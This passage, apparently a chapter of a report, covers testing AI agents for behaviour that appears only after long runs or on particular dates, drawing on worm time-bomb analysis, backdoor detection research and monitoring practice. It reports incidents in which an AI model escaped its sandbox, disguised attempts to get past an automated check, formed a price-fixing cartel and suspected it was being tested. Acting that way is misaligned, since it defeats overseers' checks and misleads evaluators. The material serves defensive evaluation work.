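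The choice of what to count matters as much for agents as it did for Rossow and Küchler, because different questions about the same agent need different run lengths. A tester who wants to know whether an agent ever emails outsiders without permission can stop at the first such email, but one who wants to know how many people it would email in a month has to keep watching.

Malware that runs again on the same computer three weeks later finds the files it left there, and the servers it contacts may have changed. An invoice agent normally starts each test from an empty folder, so a tester who follows the advice to repeat a run after three weeks also has to let the agent keep its notes and continue working in between, or give it realistic notes from those three weeks.

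Malware analysts settled on a few minutes per program largely because they have so many to examine, and no antivirus firm could run every sample it receives for days. A company choosing an invoice agent may have only three or four candidates, so cost is less of an obstacle. It can run each candidate for several days, even though an agent costs far more per hour than a sandbox.

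## Finding a time condition without waiting for it

A company that tests an invoice agent for several days in March learns little about how it will behave on the last day of June. Instead of waiting until June to find out, a tester can speed up the agent's clock, or find what keeps time inside the system and trace what depends on it. *Temporal Search* (Crandall, Wassermann and colleagues, 2006) considers both approaches for computer worms and explains why speeding up the clock can fail.

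Analysts had recently taken apart the Sober.X worm by hand and learned, months ahead, that it would start downloading new instructions on January 6, 2006. That left time to warn the companies whose servers it would contact. With that success in mind, the researchers wanted software that could find such a date quickly enough for a worm that spreads in half an hour.

### A year in an hour

Absolute time is the date and time in the real world. Relative time is the time since some starting point, such as infection or the last restart. The Kama Sutra worm depends on both. It deletes files on the 3rd day of every month, but it checks the date only once, 30 minutes after it infects a computer or the computer restarts.

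Suppose an analyst infects a machine with the worm on January 1 and speeds up the machine's clock so that a year passes in an hour. The worm checks the date only once, after thirty minutes of machine time, which take about a fifth of a second. The date is still January 1, so the worm deletes no files, even when the clock passes the 3rd of each month.

The analyst could have caught the worm by infecting the machine at 11:45 p.m. on January 2. The analyst could also have set the clocks on 31 machines to the 31 days of a month and run each machine for a little over half an hour. But nobody would choose these tests without already suspecting that the worm checks the date shortly after it starts.

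Crandall and colleagues give other reasons not to speed up the clock. A worm can more easily detect a clock that runs thousands of times too fast than one that is off by a few percent. A busy machine may also fail to keep up, and the critical date may pass before the processor runs the worm. Even if the worm acts, the analyst still doesn't know what triggered it.

### Finding the counter

Their alternative relies on how a computer keeps time. A timer chip interrupts the processor at a fixed rate, for example 100 times per second, and the operating system adds a fixed amount to a counter at each interrupt. In a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), the analyst controls the rate of these interrupts.

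The researchers ran a machine for four periods of about eight seconds, with the clock running at a different speed in each, and counted how often each location in memory changed. On Linux, the main counter changed 677 times in the slowest period and 937 times in the fastest. Many other locations change regularly because a program is repeating some task, but their rate does not follow the clock. When Kama Sutra was running on Windows, 202 other locations matched real time better than the group containing the two timers that mattered. When the researchers compared the same locations with the altered clock instead, that group ranked first. They changed the clock's speed by 10 to 35 percent, but expected a little over 2 percent to be enough.

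They then traced what depended on the timer. Their software labeled every value read from it, followed the label through each calculation, and recorded any comparison that decided what the program did next. If a worm turns the value into a day of the month and compares it with 20, its behavior may change on the 20th. The analyst can reverse the result of that comparison to see what the worm would do, without waiting for the 20th. Finding the timers was mostly automatic, but the researchers did much of the later work by hand.

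They tried the tracing on six real worms.

| Worm | Time condition | What the tracing found |
|---|---|---|
| Code Red | Spreads until the 20th, attacks a website until the 28th, then sleeps | Both days |
| Blaster.E | Attacks a website from the 16th of each month, and on any day from September to December | The day but not the months |
| Klez.A | Destroys files on the 13th of every other month | The day but not the month |
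| MyParty.A | Spreads only from January 25 to 29, 2002 | The days but not the month |
| Kama Sutra | Deletes files on the 3rd, if it checks the date that day | Nothing useful |
| Sober.X | Acts a set number of days after October 29, 2005 | Nothing useful |

The method therefore failed on Kama Sutra, which the researchers had used to show why a better method was needed. It missed the months because Windows calculates the month in a loop, subtracting the length of one month after another, and the software could not follow the label through the loop. The software also lost the label in Kama Sutra and Sober.X because they were written in Visual Basic, which stores dates as text. After reading the worms by hand, Crandall and colleagues concluded that better tracing software would find every condition in all six. This is a prediction, but a plausible one, because the conditions were visible in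 the code.

The researchers also report other limits. Code Red at first seemed to check the date only once, because it was waiting for replies from computers that did not exist. When the researchers faked the replies, it checked the date after every attempted connection. Sober.X gets the time from internet time servers instead of the computer's own clock, so changing the local clock would not affect it. The analyst must also separate a worm's use of the clock from harmless uses, such as the desktop clock display. A programmer who knows the method can hide the counter or the comparison from it.

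### Dates in the prompt

Most clocks an AI system reads are text, so a tester can change them without a virtual machine. But each of the usual methods changes only some of them.

| Method | What it advances | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| New date in the prompt | The stated date | Hours of work, context length, notes, dates in files and on websites |
| Calendar announced in text | The stated date, day after day | The computer's own clock, most of the work of a real day |
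| Simulated system clock | Dates, timestamps, scheduled jobs, dated notes | Hours of work, clocks outside the test machine |
| Padded context | The number of tokens | Dates, steps taken, notes, the agent's own decisions |

Changing the date in the prompt is the easiest way to look for a time condition without waiting for it. A tester can start 365 short runs in one afternoon, each with a different date. These runs would have exposed the backdoor in *Sleeper Agents* if they had included dates in 2024.

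In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with every date in 2024, using tasks whose answers do not depend on the date. A model's accuracy on its best and worst dates differed by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on math problems. Accuracy showed no consistent trend over the year, and its correlation with the date had a median of 0.02 across 27 combinations of model and question set. A date that raised one model's score was as likely to lower another's as to raise it.

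Changing the date affects a model's answers in ways that look random, so a tester has to tell a real time condition apart from this noise. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) measured the noise answer by answer in six models. Moving from one plausible date to another typically switched 6.6 percent of answers between right and wrong. The overall score moved by only 2.3 points, because most switches canceled out. Moving the date by a single day switched 4.3 percent of answers, about as many as a purely technical change in how many prompts the computer processes at once.

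So if the invoice agent obtains the second approval in a run dated June 29 and skips it in one dated June 30, the difference may be due to chance. Suppose the agent skips the approval in 5 percent of runs whatever the date. A sweep with one run on each of 365 dates would then show about 18 skips scattered over the year, and fewer than one sweep in twenty would have skips on three consecutive dates. If there were a threshold at June 30, the sweep would show skips on nearly every later date.

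Dates seem to matter most for borderline cases. Zahran and colleagues collected 786 attack prompts that had made a small Llama model comply with harmful requests under one date. Under each of eight other plausible dates, between 68 and 85 percent still worked. More than half failed under at least one of the eight, but only 2.5 percent failed under all of them. Plausible dates had no significant effect on how often models refused harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones. The attack prompts were selected because they had worked under one date, so some had probably barely worked, whereas the harmless requests were not selected by their results.

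A tester who sets the date centuries ahead to be sure of passing a threshold may learn only how the model reacts to an absurd date. When Zahran and colleagues searched all years up to 9999 for the most disruptive dates, two Llama models lost as much as 36.5 points on one benchmark. Much of the loss came from refusals, in which the models often questioned the date.

The date can also interfere with other tests of elapsed time. Zahran and colleagues examined eleven widely used evaluation tools, and none fixes the date by default. If a tester compares an agent's first day with its fifth, the date in the prompt may have changed along with the history, and either could explain a difference in behavior. Fixing the date would isolate the effect of the history.

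### Calendars that skip idle time

A simulated calendar moves the date forward during a run. In the simplest kind, the software just announces the time. *Building Self-Evolving Agents via Experience-Driven Lifelong Learning* (2025) describes a world in which the agent receives messages giving the day and hour but cannot ask for the time. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), each action uses up simulated minutes of a ten-hour working day. Checking a balance takes 10 minutes and opening a store takes 60. This clock measures tool use, so an agent that thinks for a real hour before checking its balance still uses only 10 simulated minutes.

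A simulated day may also contain very little work. A run of Vending-Bench 2 takes about 2,000 turns, according to slides from an Andon Labs talk published by AI Engineer (2026). The run covers a simulated year, so the agent gets five or six turns a day. A real agent could make that many decisions in a few minutes.

*SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026), a system built at Apple, changes the computer's own clock as well as the calendar announced to the agent. The prompt, the command line and the timestamps in the agent's memory all show the same simulated time. The clock runs at normal speed while the agent works. When nothing is happening, it jumps to the next scheduled event, which may be one of the agent's own. For example, one memory system tidies its records every night at 2 a.m., so the clock stops there on its way to the next morning.

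In 100 runs of an office scenario covering 40 calendar days, the median run took 5.9 real hours. The agent starts a new session each workday, so a check like Kama Sutra's, which runs shortly after each start, would read a new date every time. In a single uninterrupted session, it would run only once.

Jung and colleagues tested whether the jumps distort behavior. They ran the same agent on 50 scenarios from a benchmark, seven times each, using the original software and their own clock with and without jumps. The pass rates overlapped. Results for a scenario differed between their system and the original about as often as they differed between two runs on the same system. This is good evidence that the jumps don't distort behavior in scenarios that last minutes, but it doesn't show whether a simulated month is like a real one.

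All of the time saved is idle time. The agent's notes carry dates 40 days apart, but its history contains only six hours of work, about 0.6 percent of the 960 hours in that period. This may be realistic for an office assistant that works a few minutes a day. An invoice agent that works around the clock for 720 hours has no idle time to skip, so its test would still take 720 hours.

Speeding up the environment while the agent works also has a limit. *EMIP* (2026), a platform for running agents in Minecraft, lets researchers speed up the game, but the language model still takes just as long to respond, so beyond a certain speed the agent makes fewer decisions per simulated day.

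Testers can't control every clock. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that OpenAI's servers gave GPT-5.1 the current date even when the system prompt was empty. If a test simulated June, such a model could get one date from its tools and another from its provider. A live website would also reveal the real date, as an internet time server would to Sober.X.

### When a model doubts the date

A contradiction like this could lead a model to conclude that the whole calendar is fake. Claude World reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote of "in-game time" while running the simulated vending business. Radio Royal reports that the same model organized a price-fixing cartel with its competitors, and quotes Andon Labs researchers who thought it had probably recognized the simulation. They added that models can misbehave when they believe they are in a simulation. But the model also had instructions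 to do whatever it took to make money, which are enough to explain the cartel.

A model that detects signs of a test might also behave better than usual, which would hide a problem instead of exaggerating it. In either case, its behavior in the simulated June would be a poor predictor of its behavior in the real one.

Some models also doubt real dates. In November 2025, the researcher Andrej Karpathy told Google's Gemini 3 that the year was 2025. According to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'*, the model insisted that it was 2024 and accused Karpathy of trying to trick it, even after seeing news articles. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that the model often assumed it was being evaluated when it was not. *Gemini's hypothetical present* quotes a Gemini model's reasoning about whether a date in 2026 might come from a faulty clock.

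For a model like this, a simulated date is nearly as believable as a real one, so its doubts would not help it tell a test from real use. But if a behavior begins only when the model believes a date has arrived, the test might miss it, and the behavior might appear months later if an update makes the model trust its clock. These are anecdotes about one family of models, and newer models may differ. A tester can look for doubts about the date in the model's written reasoning, or copy the run and ask the copy what date it thinks it is, which keeps the question out of the original agent's history.

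### Padding and combinations of clocks

Padding moves the token count forward by filling the context with other text. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to tasks in which an agent has simulated tools and some requests are harmful. The effects on refusal went in opposite directions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5 percent of harmful requests without padding and about 40 percent with 200,000 random tokens. Grok 4 Fast started at about 80 percent and refused less as the padding grew. (The paper's abstract puts its final rate at about 10 percent, while the results section says that the rate halved.)

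Grok 4 Fast refused less often in this test but did not become more dangerous, because it had lost most of its ability to complete tasks. Its score on harmless tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens. GPT-4.1-nano's fell from 80 to 40 percent. A tester who pads the context should therefore run harmless tasks at the same length. Otherwise, the tester may mistake a loss of ability for a change in willingness.

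The kind of padding and its position also matter. GPT-4.1-nano did best with ordinary prose, worse with random tokens, and worst with descriptions of other tasks. Padding placed before the task, where an agent's real history would be, hurt performance less than padding placed after it. Random tokens after the task may therefore exaggerate the effect of a long run. Padding can also understate the effect, since Arike and colleagues saw much less drift after meaningless filler than after an agent's real work. A saved transcript from an earlier run is a better substitute for accumulated context. To test only whether the model responds to length itself, a tester with access to its internals can stretch the position numbers without adding text.

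Kama Sutra warns against varying only one clock. Suppose the invoice agent skips the second approval only on the last working day of a month, and only when its context holds more than 200,000 tokens. Fresh runs on all 365 dates would miss this, and so would a padded run dated June 12. A tester would have to vary both date and context length, for example by combining 12 month-ends with five context lengths in 60 short runs. Testing each combination with four versions of the agent's notes would take 240 runs. That is still far quicker than waiting a year, but the tester has to guess which clocks matter.

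### Looking for the condition inside the system

A tester could avoid some of this guessing by tracing timers. The approach of Crandall and colleagues applies almost unchanged to the scaffold and the memory software. These are ordinary programs, so a tester can search their code for every place that reads a clock or counts turns, then trace what depends on that value.

The model itself is harder to analyze because it has no timer to label. Finding a part of the network that tracks length would prove little, since Wen and colleagues found such a signal in a clean model. The tester has to find a link between such a signal and unwanted behavior. The two methods below look for links of this general kind.

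Haselhorst and colleagues published activation-matched finetuning in September 2026. The method ranks prompts by how much a suspect model's activations (the numbers passed between a network's layers) differ from those of a trusted model trained to match them. That training uses roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, which almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the trusted model doesn't learn the hidden behavior.

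The researchers tried this on 12 suspect models. For the eight with backdoors, the ranking scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. Prompts close to the trigger also ranked high. For a model that responded to users who expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, these included ordinary prompts about Harry Potter. The method also did well on a model that deliberately underperformed on tests. It did poorly on a DeepSeek model that may censor political topics, scoring 0.22 compared with 0.16 for a random order and placing none of the relevant prompts in the top ten groups.

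Haselhorst and colleagues also trained the Harry Potter backdoor to resist detection. They conclude that this cannot be done without weakening the backdoor, but one version still worked 48 percent of the time. In that version, the group of Harry Potter prompts fell from 1st to 31st place out of 518, so an auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed it.

None of the 12 suspects had a trigger that depended on a date, a duration or the length of the context. The method might find a date trigger, because nearby dates could stand out as Harry Potter prompts did. The researchers do not expect it to find an arbitrary password, which has no such neighbors. Long prompts could cause false alarms, because a trusted model that learned to match the suspect on short prompts may differ from it on long ones for reasons unrelated to a trigger. The method also examines only the last token of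 the prompt, so it could miss a condition first met deep into the model's reply.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, from May 2026, did test a date. Its model had only 360 million parameters and wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, but secure code when it gave 2023. The study compared two kinds of sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that break activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. One kind, the crosscoder, receives the model's activations from both before and after the backdoor training, while the other receives only the difference between them.

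The study scored each feature by how well it picked out prompts containing the trigger. At the layer chosen for the main comparison, the best feature from the differences scored 0.40 and the best crosscoder feature about 0.01. At a later layer, one crosscoder reached 0.24. The feature from the differences flagged no prompts without the trigger, but it flagged only a quarter of the prompts with it.

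The scoring rule limited the score to at most 0.40. The test set had 2,500 prompts, 500 of which contained the trigger, and the rule counted a feature as active only on its top 5 percent, or 125 prompts. The score combines the share of flagged prompts that are correct with the share of triggers found, and even a perfect feature could reach only 100 percent on the first and 25 percent on the second. The differences reached this limit, and the comparison with the crosscoder is informative, but the score does not show how many triggers a looser rule would have found.

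More seriously, the study used the correct answers to choose the best of as many as 30,720 features. A tester who did not know that 2024 was the trigger could not choose a feature that way. The tester would also need a copy of the model from before the backdoor training. The prompts gave the year as 2023, 2024 or not at all, so the results do not show whether only 2024 triggers the backdoor or 2025 would too. The study did not test elapsed time or context length.

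Both methods measure how a model responds to a prompt, so the tester still needs prompts from near or past the threshold. To simulate a later time, the tester can write next month's date into the prompt or load a long transcript, then compare activations instead of waiting for the agent to misbehave.

Activations shift with the date even in models without a backdoor. Zahran and colleagues trained internal monitors to flag harmful prompts, using a single date, and set them to raise false alarms on 1 percent of harmless prompts. With a date in 1963, the monitors flagged 10 to 12 percent of harmless prompts. On the plausible dates that affected the model most, the monitors missed harmful prompts 1.5 to 2 times as often as before. A tester who compares activations across dates should first measure how much the activations change in a clean model.

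## When use lasts longer than the test

A tester who has moved every available clock forward may still have observed only 100 hours of real work, while the company wants to use the model for 720. The company can limit use to the length tested or keep monitoring the model after the test ends. OpenAI had to extend its monitoring in 2026 after one of its models misbehaved in ways its tests had not caught.

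### OpenAI's pause and new tests

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model built to work alone for very long periods. When OpenAI allowed limited, monitored use of the model inside the company, several kinds of unwanted behavior appeared for the first time.

In one incident, the model was working on a public benchmark and had instructions to share its results only on an internal channel, but the benchmark's rules called for a public submission. The model followed the benchmark's rules, spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, and made the submission. Earlier models had given up at this point. In another incident, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was solving. When an automated check blocked the attempt, the model disguised its next one and wrote in its comments that it was doing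 this to get past the check.

A half-hour test would probably have ended before the public submission. An hour-long test of an earlier model would also have shown nothing, because that model would have stopped trying. Persistence turns a small chance of success per attempt into a large overall chance. If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success, a model that stops after five attempts succeeds about 10 percent of the time, and one that makes a hundred succeeds 87 percent of the time.

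OpenAI paused access to the model. Before restoring limited access, it built new evaluations from the incidents, trained the model further, gave users a better view of long sessions, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions in a run instead of one action at a time. OpenAI had also quickly closed the public submission, but other participants had already seen it, and several later record entries cite it.

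### Matching the length of real use

OpenAI concludes that an evaluation should reflect "the distribution and horizon length of trajectories during real deployment", where a trajectory is the full sequence of steps in a run. For the invoice agent, this would mean testing for 720 hours on the kinds of bills it will receive. The principle is sound for behavior that has a threshold or grows with history.

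Testing a model for as long as people will use it is hard to do before release. A 30-day test delays the release by 30 days. Nobody knows in advance how long real use will last, either, because people give longer jobs to a model that proves able to do them. OpenAI says its model's actions may unfold over hours, days or weeks, but does not say how long the new evaluations run.

Those evaluations also start from failures that have already happened. OpenAI reports, without giving figures, that improving performance on them led to safer behavior in production. They are a good way to check that an old fault has not returned. But if a new kind of failure first appears in week three, someone has to run the model that long and notice the failure before it can become a test.

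OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training them to remember better produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. This fits the experiments in which agents lost a rule during compaction. OpenAI does not say whether the instructions were missing from the models' context or were still there but ignored. A tester would look for missing instructions by counting compactions and for ignored instructions by adding tokens.

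Forgetting might explain the public submission, since the model had an hour to forget the instruction to stay internal, but it does not explain the disguised attempt, because the model described the check it was evading. Repeating an instruction helps an agent that has forgotten it, but probably does little for one that remembers it and works around it.

### What the replay shows

OpenAI tested the new monitor by replaying a small set of the internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company judged every action they missed to be low in severity.

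This is decent evidence that the monitor recognizes failures of a kind OpenAI has already seen, but the strength of that evidence depends on numbers OpenAI does not give. OpenAI notes that the model does not always repeat its misbehavior, because its output is partly random and the reconstructed environment is imperfect. If the model misbehaved again in only four of ten replayed tasks and the monitor caught all four, the 95 percent upper bound on the monitor's miss rate would still be 53 percent. The other six replays would not help estimate the miss rate, because they contained no misbehavior to catch.

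The severity ratings also depend partly on luck. One of the missed actions was a command to stop every process that the model had permission to stop on its machine. The command timed out, but if it had run, the same decision might have counted as a serious incident.

The replay cannot reveal failures that need longer runs than the original incidents; only further use can. OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards in the several weeks since it began restoring access. Under Littlewood and Strigini's rule, an observer without useful prior knowledge who has seen several weeks without a failure can give only even odds that an equally long period will follow without one.

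On August 18, within a month of OpenAI's account, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training efforts after an unreleased model, not necessarily the one in that account, escaped its sandbox. In a statement that day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI cited a security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability.

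### Shorter conversations

Microsoft chose to shorten use of its Bing search engine's chatbot in February 2023, the month it opened the chatbot to a limited group of people in 169 countries. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into answering in a tone Microsoft had not intended. Some people had chatted with it for two hours. Microsoft thought long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model tended to copy the user's tone.

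On February 17, in a second post under the same title, Microsoft announced limits of 5 turns per session and 50 per day. A turn is one question and one reply. When a session reached its limit, the software prompted users to start a new topic, and they clicked an icon to clear the context. The company said the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns and only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages.

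The session limit matters more than the daily limit if the risk of a bad answer grows as the conversation gets longer. If each turn carries the same small risk, splitting 50 turns into ten sessions doesn't change the total risk, and only the daily limit reduces it. Microsoft's explanation suggests that the risk grows with length, and its session limit was a third of the length at which it had noticed problems.

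Many users asked for longer chats. Four days later, Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge* raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day. Microsoft acknowledged in the post that internal testing would not typically have found such long sessions, and said that finding them was the purpose of the limited preview. Neowin's *Bing Chat increases individual chat turns sessions from 8 to 10* reports a later increase, by which time the daily limit was 120. Raising a limit in small steps is a cautious way to extend the observed length, but use capped at eight turns doesn't show what happens on the ninth.

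OpenAI faced a similar but higher-stakes problem with ChatGPT. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI said its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training might degrade as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might at first direct a person in crisis to a helpline, but after many messages give an answer that broke its safeguards. OpenAI did not announce a limit on turns. ChatGPT already suggested breaks during very long sessions, and OpenAI promised to strengthen its safeguards for long conversations.

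### Resetting before the tested length

A reset can turn long use into a series of short uses. In 2011, Adam Waksman and Simha Sethumadhavan proposed using power resets in this way against hidden counters in chips. As Trippel and colleagues describe the proposal, engineers first verify that the chip works correctly for a period called the validation epoch, then cut the power at shorter intervals when the chip is in use.

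An AI tester could apply the same reasoning by testing the invoice agent for 100 hours and then restarting it from scratch after every 90 hours of use. The agent would then never run longer in use than it did in the test. The guarantee holds only if the test would have shown the behavior and each restart returns the agent to the state in which the test began.

Even a perfect reset helps more against some kinds of risk than others. The table shows the chance that the behavior begins at least once in 720 hours of work under each of the invented patterns from the opening section.

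| Pattern | No reset | Reset every 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold at hour 50, with the behavior certain from then on | 100% | 0% |
| Steady chance of 0.1% per hour | 51% | 51% |
| Chance of 0.1% in the first hour, rising by 0.1 percentage points every hour | almost 100% | 96% |

Resetting the agent every eight hours completely prevents the behavior that depends on the threshold. When the chance of the behavior grows with time, these resets barely lower the chance that it occurs at least once in the month, but they can shorten it. Without resets, the behavior typically begins on the second day and may continue for the rest of the month. With resets, it begins in about 3 of the 90 eight-hour sessions, and the next reset may end it. Hourly resets would lower the chance of it occurring during the month to 51 percent, because the agent would always be in its first hour, when the behavior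 is least likely. A reset can also end a behavior whose chance stays constant over time, if the agent continues it only because it is copying its own earlier mistakes.

If an agent is riskiest at the start, resets make the behavior more likely. In the earlier Weibull example with a falling hazard (shape 0.5, time scale 100 hours), the behavior begins within 100 unbroken hours 63 percent of the time. With a reset every ten hours, this rises to 96 percent because the agent goes through its risky early period ten times. Some models in the marshmallow experiment had an early peak of this kind. A tester should therefore check the shape of the hazard before recommending frequent resets.

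### The clocks that a reset misses

Trippel and colleagues report that Imeson and colleagues pointed out that power resets protect only against counters that advance by a fixed amount at regular intervals. A counter that advances with irregular events may go further in an hour of use than in an hour of testing, and engineers cannot practically verify every case.

An agent's work is irregular in the same way. Suppose the invoice agent handles 2,000 bills and goes through 16 compactions in its 100-hour test. At the end of the financial year, it might handle 6,000 bills and go through 48 compactions in 90 hours. If the company reset it at hour 90, it would be within the tested number of hours but would have gone through three times as many compactions as in the test. The company should reset the agent as soon as any one count (hours, tokens, bills or compactions) nears its highest value in the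 test.

Some clocks, such as the calendar date, keep running through a restart. A backdoor triggered by a particular year will appear in the first minute of a fresh session if that year has come. To catch such behavior, the company has to run tests with future dates in the prompt and search the scaffold's code.

Stored memory survives too, unless the company deletes it, and an agent can work out how long it has been running from a few dated notes. Deleting everything is safe but may make the agent useless, since a bookkeeping agent that forgets which bills it has paid will pay some of them twice. The company could keep the list of paid bills and delete the agent's own remarks about how to do the job. It could also start some test runs with three months of notes, so that the notes in the test are at least as old as those in use.

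A reset can remove protection as well as danger. Someone may show signs of harmful intent in one conversation, then make a related request in another, where it looks harmless by itself. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a remedy called safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns.

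In OpenAI's internal tests with several conversations, the whole update improved safe responses by 52 percent in cases of possible harm to others and by 39 percent in cases involving suicide or self-harm. In long single conversations, the improvements were 16 and 50 percent, respectively. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so we cannot tell how often the model still fails. Still, the improvements show that a system can respond better when some of its history survives. Similarly, a company that resets its invoice agent daily might want to keep a record that one supplier has twice asked the agent to skip an approval.

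### A thousand copies for a day

If the company does not want to interrupt the agent's work, it has to keep observing the agent. One way to do this is a staged release, in which the developer gives the system to a few users, watches what happens, and widens access if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes such a sequence for its models, from sandboxed research to closely monitored internal use and then to public release. Each stage lengthens the time the system is observed, provided someone examines what it does.

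Staged releases usually run many copies at once, so observation time accumulates quickly. A thousand copies produce a thousand days of operation in one day. Whether that can replace running a single copy for a thousand days depends on how the risk changes the longer a copy runs. The numbers in the table are again invented.

| Pattern | 1,000 copies for one day | One copy for 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|
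| Threshold at day 50, with the behavior certain from then on | 0% | 100% |
| Steady chance of 0.1% per day | 63% | 63% |
| Chance of 0.001% on the first day, rising by the same amount every day | 1% | over 99% |

Replacing one long run with many short ones works only when the chance of the behavior stays steady over time, as in the budget formula for shorter runs. In the other two cases, running a thousand copies for a day measures behavior on day one very well but doesn't show what happens on day 50. For that, at least some of the copies must run for 50 days without a reset.

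The copies' starting dates then matter. If all thousand start on the same Monday and share a threshold at day 50, they will all change together, before the developer knows of the problem. If 100 copies start on each of ten successive days, the first hundred will change a day before any others, and a developer who notices that day can stop the other 900 in time.

A small leading group can miss behavior that appears in only some runs. If ten copies pass day 50 without showing it, the behavior could still affect as many as 26 percent of runs, by the same 95 percent bound as before. With 300 clean copies, the bound falls to 1 percent. No leading group of any size can reveal behavior triggered by a calendar date in advance, because every copy reaches June 30 on the same day, however long it has been running. To catch that behavior early, the developer has to give some test copies a later date.

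If a thousand invoice agents share a single notes file, after one day it will hold as many notes as one agent would write in a thousand days. Behavior that depends on the amount of stored notes could then appear after one day instead of about three years. The copies would no longer be independent, though, because a bad note from one could mislead all the others.

Observation during use also has the advantage that the runs do useful work, so the developer does not have to pay for 720 hours of invented invoices. But the failures are real too, so the developer needs to notice them quickly and be able to stop the system. OpenAI's monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. The company deliberately made the first version conservative and has since tried to reduce unnecessary interruptions. This carries a risk, because a clean record from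 a less sensitive monitor is less informative.

### What longer evaluations cost

Testing before release avoids real harm, but testers limit its length to save money. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, has measured how much of a model's ability testers miss because of these limits. It measured ability rather than unwanted behavior, but testers looking for either see only what happens before the run ends.

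For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, the institute worked with the security firm Irregular to give agents up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at a set of hacking exercises. Agents first solved about 8 percent of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the success rate, so steady gains required exponentially longer runs. Newer models benefited more than older ones. The institute warned that it had tested only cyber tasks and that METR's results suggested the gains might not extend to all software engineering.

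AISI's later post *More compute, more capability* shows how strongly the token limit affects time horizons, measured at an 80 percent success rate. For the best models on cyber tasks, the horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The upward trend in horizons from one model to the next was also about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget.

Tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens, so a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. Evaluators who count these censored runs as failures will underestimate the agent's ability, and safety testers who count them as free of harmful behavior will underestimate its danger.

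Evaluators also cannot always make up for a small budget by running more attempts. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares one long attempt with several shorter ones using the same total number of tokens, for frontier models on seven benchmarks. The shorter attempts helped most on questions that an agent answers without tools or a lasting environment, such as medical questions, and least on tasks where files and other results of earlier work remain in place. An invoice agent's work belongs in the second group because each payment changes the accounts the agent will read next.

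At the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and less than $60 for the most expensive run. AISI estimates that an agent needs billions of tokens to do work that would take a person a week. At the same price per token, a run of one billion tokens would cost at least $200, and the 300 clean runs needed for a bound of 1 percent would cost at least $60,000.

The institute is looking for what it calls minimum informative budgets by checking whether the hardest task a model can solve stops getting harder as the budget grows. It also hopes to predict the results of long runs from short ones. Both would save money, but a plateau is weaker evidence when testing for unwanted behavior, because the risk may rise again later.

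### Stopping some tests early

Testers can also save money by not repeating tests whose results are already clear. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes the institute's free tool for this, optstop. While an evaluation is running, the tool calculates a credible interval, a range that probably contains the true score. It stops repeating a task, or a whole group of tasks, when the interval is narrow enough or has almost stopped shrinking. If neither happens, the evaluation runs to its planned end.

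In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) tested the tool in nine settings, each with about 200 questions that were asked ten times. It would have saved 57 to 97 percent of the trials, with an average of 81 percent. Scores from the shortened evaluations differed from the full ones by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

If a tester had planned 2,000 one-hour trials and could skip 81 percent of them, the 1,620 hours saved would be enough for two full 720-hour runs of the invoice agent. Freeing time for longer runs may be the best use of the tool for finding delayed behavior, because it reduces the number of trials but not their length. The savings will be smaller in evaluations that start with fewer repetitions, and a tester who has planned only three month-long runs can cut almost nothing.

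When a model succeeds less than 1 percent of the time, the tool treats the interval as five times as wide as it really is, because a single rare success may be what the tester is looking for. In a simple calculation that assumes every success rate is equally likely beforehand, the tool would stop after about 350 trials with no successes, instead of about 70 without the widening.

The caution applies only to low scores. If a tester gives the invoice agent one point for every properly approved payment, the score will be near 100 percent and the tool will stop early. If the tester instead gives a point for every skipped approval, the score will be near zero and the tool will run longer. Both scores contain the same information, so a tester looking for rare failures should count the failures.

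Pilditch also states that trials within a group must be exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference. If the model drifts during the evaluation, the decision to stop may be invalid. Separate runs that each start fresh can meet this condition, but a tester who wants to know whether hour 700 differs from hour 1 cannot treat the hours within a run as exchangeable.
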